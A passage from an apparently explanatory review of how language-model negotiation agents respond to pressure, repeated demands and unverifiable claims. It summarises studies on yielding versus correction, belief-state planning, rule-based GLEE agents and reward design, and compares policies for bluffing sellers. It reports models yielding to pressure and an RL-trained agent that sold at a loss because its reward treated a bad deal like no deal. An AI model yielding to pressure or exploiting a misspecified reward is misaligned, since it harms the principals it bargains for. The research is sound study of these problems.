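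Ma and colleagues also ranked neurons inside the models by how much each contributed to yielding and to correction. Between 38% and 90% of the top 50 for one behaviour were also in the top 50 for the other, while chance would produce an overlap below 0.03%. The average shifts in internal activity for the two behaviours also pointed in similar directions, with cosines between 0.40 and 0.84, where 1 would mean identical directions. But both measures compare a model that has received a second message with one that hasn't, so some of the similarity may come from receiving any second message, whatever it says.

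If the two behaviours share a mechanism, an intervention has to avoid the shared part. The researchers removed the overlap between the two directions, then adjusted the models' internal activity. The number of settings that improved correction without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36, though most gains were a few points. They tested this on only one question set.

These findings are suggestive for bargaining, where pressure and evidence often arrive in the same message, but bargaining itself was not tested. Every reference note was true and supported the right answer, whereas a seller's evidence can be weak or forged. In a quiz, giving a note less weight because the user presents it as an opinion looks like an error, but an agent should give less weight to a document that comes from the seller. An agent may also learn from a refusal and still be right to keep its offer unchanged.

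The costs of the two errors also differ in bargaining. Suppose training changed the buying agent in the running example by the amounts in the table's first row. The share of negotiations in which it pays $80 would fall by 33 percentage points when the seller shows no invoice and by 54 points when the seller shows one. As before, 90% of high-cost sellers and 2% of low-cost ones can show an invoice. The agent would save $8.86 per negotiation on sellers without an invoice and lose $2.61 on sellers with one. Its profit would rise by about $6 per negotiation, so an experimenter who measured only profit would call the training a success. But the agent would have largely stopped responding to invoices, and about one negotiation in seven would newly fail because it ignored an honest seller's proof.

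### Turning dialogue into probabilities

Another approach restricts how the conversation can affect the offer, without changing the model's training. Cui and Lin (2026) built such a system, BOND, in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, and tested it on recorded negotiations between people dividing food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Each person privately ranked the three goods, so there were six possible rankings.

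At each turn, a language model with 8 billion parameters scores how well the dialogue fits each ranking. Bayes' rule turns the scores into probabilities. A planner then lists every possible division of the goods and chooses the one with the highest total of

own points + expected points for the counterpart.

Cui and Lin measured the probabilities by their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Over 1,054 turns, BOND scored 0.085. Giving all six rankings equal probability, as one would with no information, would score 0.139. The researchers also took probabilities from five repeated answers by a prompted model with 70 billion parameters, which scored 0.194, worse than equal probabilities.

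BOND did badly when it scored only the counterpart's newest remark and combined the results with Bayes' rule, with a best Brier score of 0.176. The main version scores the whole dialogue each time and relies on the language model to combine the evidence. That is a serious limitation for studying insistence, because an agent that hears "I can't go lower" for the third time has to judge what the third statement adds.

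The separation between belief and action also weakened when Cui and Lin trained a single model to imitate the whole system. This model writes out its probabilities before its action, and its Brier score was a respectable 0.114. But its actions hardly depended on those probabilities. Replacing them with the true ranking changed the action on only 1.5% of turns, and replacing them with a false ranking changed it on 1.8%.

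The tests also don't show that BOND gets better deals, because they compared its decisions with people's and didn't measure payoffs. A planner that gave every ranking equal probability matched people's accept-or-reject decisions slightly better than BOND did.

The method would need two changes before it could negotiate a price. The planner values the counterpart's points as highly as its own, and in a sale every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller loses, so it would rate all prices between the buyer's and seller's limits equally. The scores would also have to account for how often a bluffer says the same thing, because people have more reason to lie about the lowest price they would take than about preferring water to firewood.

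### Agents that keep words away from the price

Some recent agents use formulas or fixed rules to choose the numbers. Several of them competed in GLEE, a set of economic games introduced by Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024). In its bargaining games, two players divide a sum that may shrink with delay. In its negotiation games, they haggle over a product's price with no penalty for delay. In its persuasion games, which last 20 rounds, a seller who knows a product's quality chooses whether to recommend it.

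The original study collected more than 80,000 games between 13 language models and recruited 3,405 people to play against models. In price negotiations, allowing free-text messages changed the rate of efficient outcomes by two percentage points or less. Hiding each side's values from the other lowered that rate by about 12 points in the longest games. A competition in August 2026 ranked agents by comparing their payoffs with those of other agents in the same role and conditions.

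*Fixed concessions and a repeated message.* Arnold (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, entered an agent in which a language model writes the messages but has no say over the offers. In price negotiations, an offer starts from

offer = r + (1 − t^(1/β)) × (a − r)

where r is the agent's own limit, a is its opening offer, t is the fraction of the rounds used up, and β is set to 0.85. No amount of anger can change this offer, but waiting can. Before other adjustments, a buyer with a limit of $100 that opened at $40 would offer about $67 halfway through and pass $80 with more than a quarter of the rounds left, whatever it had learned about the seller.

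The agent also estimates the counterpart's limit. It uses only prices that the counterpart rejects outright, since counter-offers are biased. Arnold treats a rejected price as a firm bound on the counterpart's value, although sellers also refuse profitable offers when they hope for better ones.

Other rules deal with surprising or repeated behaviour. In one bargaining game, the agent raised its estimate of the opponent's patience from 0.82 to 0.92 after a single demand, on a scale where 1 is perfectly patient, and conceded heavily. It now makes only a quarter of the first adjustment its formula gives. To offset this caution, it counts the latest demand twice if three in a row show no real concession. By contrast, when it plays the buyer in a persuasion game, it treats a message repeated for three rounds as uninformative.

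The agent also accepts any profitable offer that its counterpart has stopped changing, to avoid losing the deal. When values are hidden, a seller that knew this rule could get $95 from the buyer in the running example by asking for it three times.

Arnold tested the agent in 13,200 simulated games against 11 invented types of opponent. Switching off its estimates of the opponent lowered its average negotiation score only from −0.251 to −0.262, well within random variation. Against a hardliner that never conceded, the agent usually reached no deal. It finished 55th of 198 teams in the live competition, so its protection from tone did not make it an especially strong bargainer.

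The agent in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) uses no language model during play. Each side's value must be one of four multiples of a base price, and the agent can use this to infer the counterpart's limit more easily. It follows the rule that "a frozen ask is an anchor, not a reservation", so a counterpart can't establish a limit just by repeating a price.

Over 117,280 games, the agent reached an overall rating of 2,056, where 2,000 is the middle of the field. Price negotiation was its weakest game, at 1,938. Srivastava and Aqlan attribute this to games where values were hidden and rule-based opponents rarely accepted counter-offers. Treating every frozen price as an anchor protects an agent from bluffers, but some of those opponents may have been at their limits. The researchers didn't test this rule separately, so its contribution is unknown.

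The best evidence on individual rules comes from *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026), which randomly assigned versions of its agents' policies to live games. Prices learned from past games raised the agents' negotiation results by 7 percentile points over 21,168 games. The gain came mainly from games where both sides' values were visible. When values were hidden, the learned prices did no better than a fixed schedule.

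In bargaining games, the agent's developers tried to help it learn from refusals by basing its expectations on the offer just rejected. This lowered results by about 2 percentile points, and they dropped it. The agent had learned from games played while opponents were becoming tougher, so it underestimated what it could gain by rejecting an offer, asked for too little and accepted too much. It was responding to outdated data, though an observer might have called this deference. The same opponents' acceptance rate for nearly equal offers fell from 45% to 33% within 18 hours, so even a carefully measured likelihood ratio may soon be wrong.

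A richer description of the counterpart may not help much either. *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a set of rules to label opponents in price negotiations, and the most common label was hardliner, at 44.6%. Giving agents a structured summary of the opponent's behaviour raised their negotiation results by 1.9 percentile points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Like Arnold's simulations, this suggests that it is easier to stop wording from affecting an offer than to work out how a hard line should change it.

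### Rewards that treat a bad deal like no deal

An agent could instead learn from experience when to hold firm, if its training rewards the right decisions. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market for this purpose in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. A buyer and a seller with private limits have ten rounds to agree on a price for an ordinary consumer product. They make binding offers through commands that are separate from their messages, so the record shows exactly who conceded and when.

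The researchers first ran 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025. Conceding quickly did not lead to more agreements. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up 67% of its remaining room to concede per round in the deals it made. It closed 86.4% of the possible deals and kept 24.3% of the surplus, the worst result on both measures. OpenAI's o3 gave up 47% per round, closed 98.0% and kept 47.2%. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that slower concessions caused the better results. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did much better as a seller.

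Some of the concessions were clearly mistakes. In a third of the negotiations, no price suited both sides. When o3 was the buyer in these cases, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5%. Nothing the sellers could have learned about o3 would have justified these sales. But o3 chose both its words and its offers, so the results don't show which led the sellers to concede.

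Bergemann and colleagues then trained two small Qwen3 models, first to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself, and then with reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. Imitation made the models much firmer. The smaller model's share of the surplus as a buyer rose from 22% to 41% against GPT-4.1, but the share of possible deals that the larger model closed as a seller fell from 97% to 49%. Reinforcement learning reversed both changes. The smaller model's share of the surplus fell to 20%, and the larger model closed 99% of possible deals.

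When no worthwhile deal existed, the smaller model sold at a loss to o3-mini in 4% of cases before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues trace this reversal to the reward. Its outcome-based part is the agent's share of the surplus if there is a deal, and zero otherwise. A sale at a loss also earns zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer walking away. Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for such deals and a wider range of training opponents.

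Another part of the reward penalizes an agent for proposing worse terms than the counterpart has already rejected, which could discourage correct bargaining. In the running example, if 25% of low-cost sellers would refuse $60, the buyer should respond to a refusal by lowering its offer to $40. The penalty would apply to that lower offer, although this part accounts for at most a tenth of the total reward.

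### Policies for claims that nobody can check

A developer can also give the agent a simple policy, such as asking for proof, asking for a commitment or fixing a limit in advance. All three give some protection against bluffing, but they treat an honest seller without proof differently. Suppose every seller in the running example claims a cost of $80, and the claim is true for 30% of them. The agent has one offer left, and 2% of low-cost sellers can forge a convincing document. The table shows how the agent's average gain depends on how many honest sellers have a document. For comparison, it includes an agent that believes every claim.

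| Policy | 90% have proof | 50% have proof | None have proof | Honest sellers who lose the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $80 to anyone who claims it | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 | None |
| Fix a limit of $40 in advance | $42.00 | $42.00 | $42.00 | All |
| Pay $80 only for a document | $46.84 | $44.44 | $41.44 | Those without a document |
| Pay $80 only for a commitment | $45.20 | $45.20 | $45.20 | None |

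The last row assumes that every honest seller and 10% of low-cost sellers would accept the commitment.

**Asking for proof** works well when most honest sellers have some. If only half do, 15% of all negotiations fail even though both sides could have gained, and each failure costs the agent $20. Refusing sellers without proof is still right on average, because the agent can't tell the honest ones from the far more numerous bluffers. It would be wrong if 90% of sellers had high costs and half of those could prove it. A seller without proof would then still have a 0.82 probability of having high costs, so the agent should pay $80. The agent should therefore use a seller's response to a demand for proof to update its estimate, rather than make proof an absolute condition. Checking proof also has a cost, and overspending on checks separated the worst receivers from the best in MixTalk.

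**Trading a concession for a commitment** can help an honest seller who has no documents. The agent could offer $80 if the seller agrees to refund the whole price should it sell the same item for less than $80 within a month, on a platform that records every sale. A seller whose cost is $80 doesn't want to sell for less, so the condition normally costs it nothing. A bluffer gains $40 from the higher price, but if it was going to sell to three other customers at $60, it would have to give up $60 of profit or refund $80. Either loss exceeds the gain, so it should refuse.

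A bluffer with no other customers can safely accept these terms, and the agent should stop offering them if more than about 21% of low-cost sellers would accept. Honest sellers also bear some risk, because one that needs to clear unsold stock two weeks later must either keep it or pay a refund, even though its original claim was true.

The agent should be careful about asking for a free extra instead. At a price of $80, a seller whose cost is $80 has no profit to pay for a longer warranty, while a bluffer has $40 of profit. The bluffer is therefore more likely to agree, so agreement is evidence against the seller's claim about its cost.

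**Fixing a limit in advance** fully protects against tone and repetition, and it has some theoretical support. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues cite a classic result by Harris and Raviv (1981) and Riley and Zeckhauser (1983) that a seller who is unsure of the buyer's value, but has a prior belief about it, does best to set a fixed price. By the same reasoning, the buyer in the running example does better by making a single offer of $40 than by opening at $60 and raising its offer after a refusal.

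With a fixed limit, every honest high-cost seller loses the sale, including those who could have proved their cost. The limit can also reduce the agent's earnings if it rests on a wrong belief about how many sellers have high costs. If 80% of sellers really had high costs, an agent that never went above $40 would earn $12 on average, compared with $20 if it offered $80.

The developer can reduce both problems by deciding in advance how the agent should respond to evidence, instead of fixing its price. The instructions might let the agent pay $80 if it has the refund agreement or an invoice that the platform obtained from the supplier, and $40 otherwise. The agent can then learn from the listed kinds of evidence, but an angry message can't add to the list. Sellers will look for the cheapest way to satisfy the rule, so the developer would need to keep checking how many low-cost sellers qualify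 for the higher price. An honest seller whose evidence isn't on the list would still be turned away unless the agent could refer the case to its owner.
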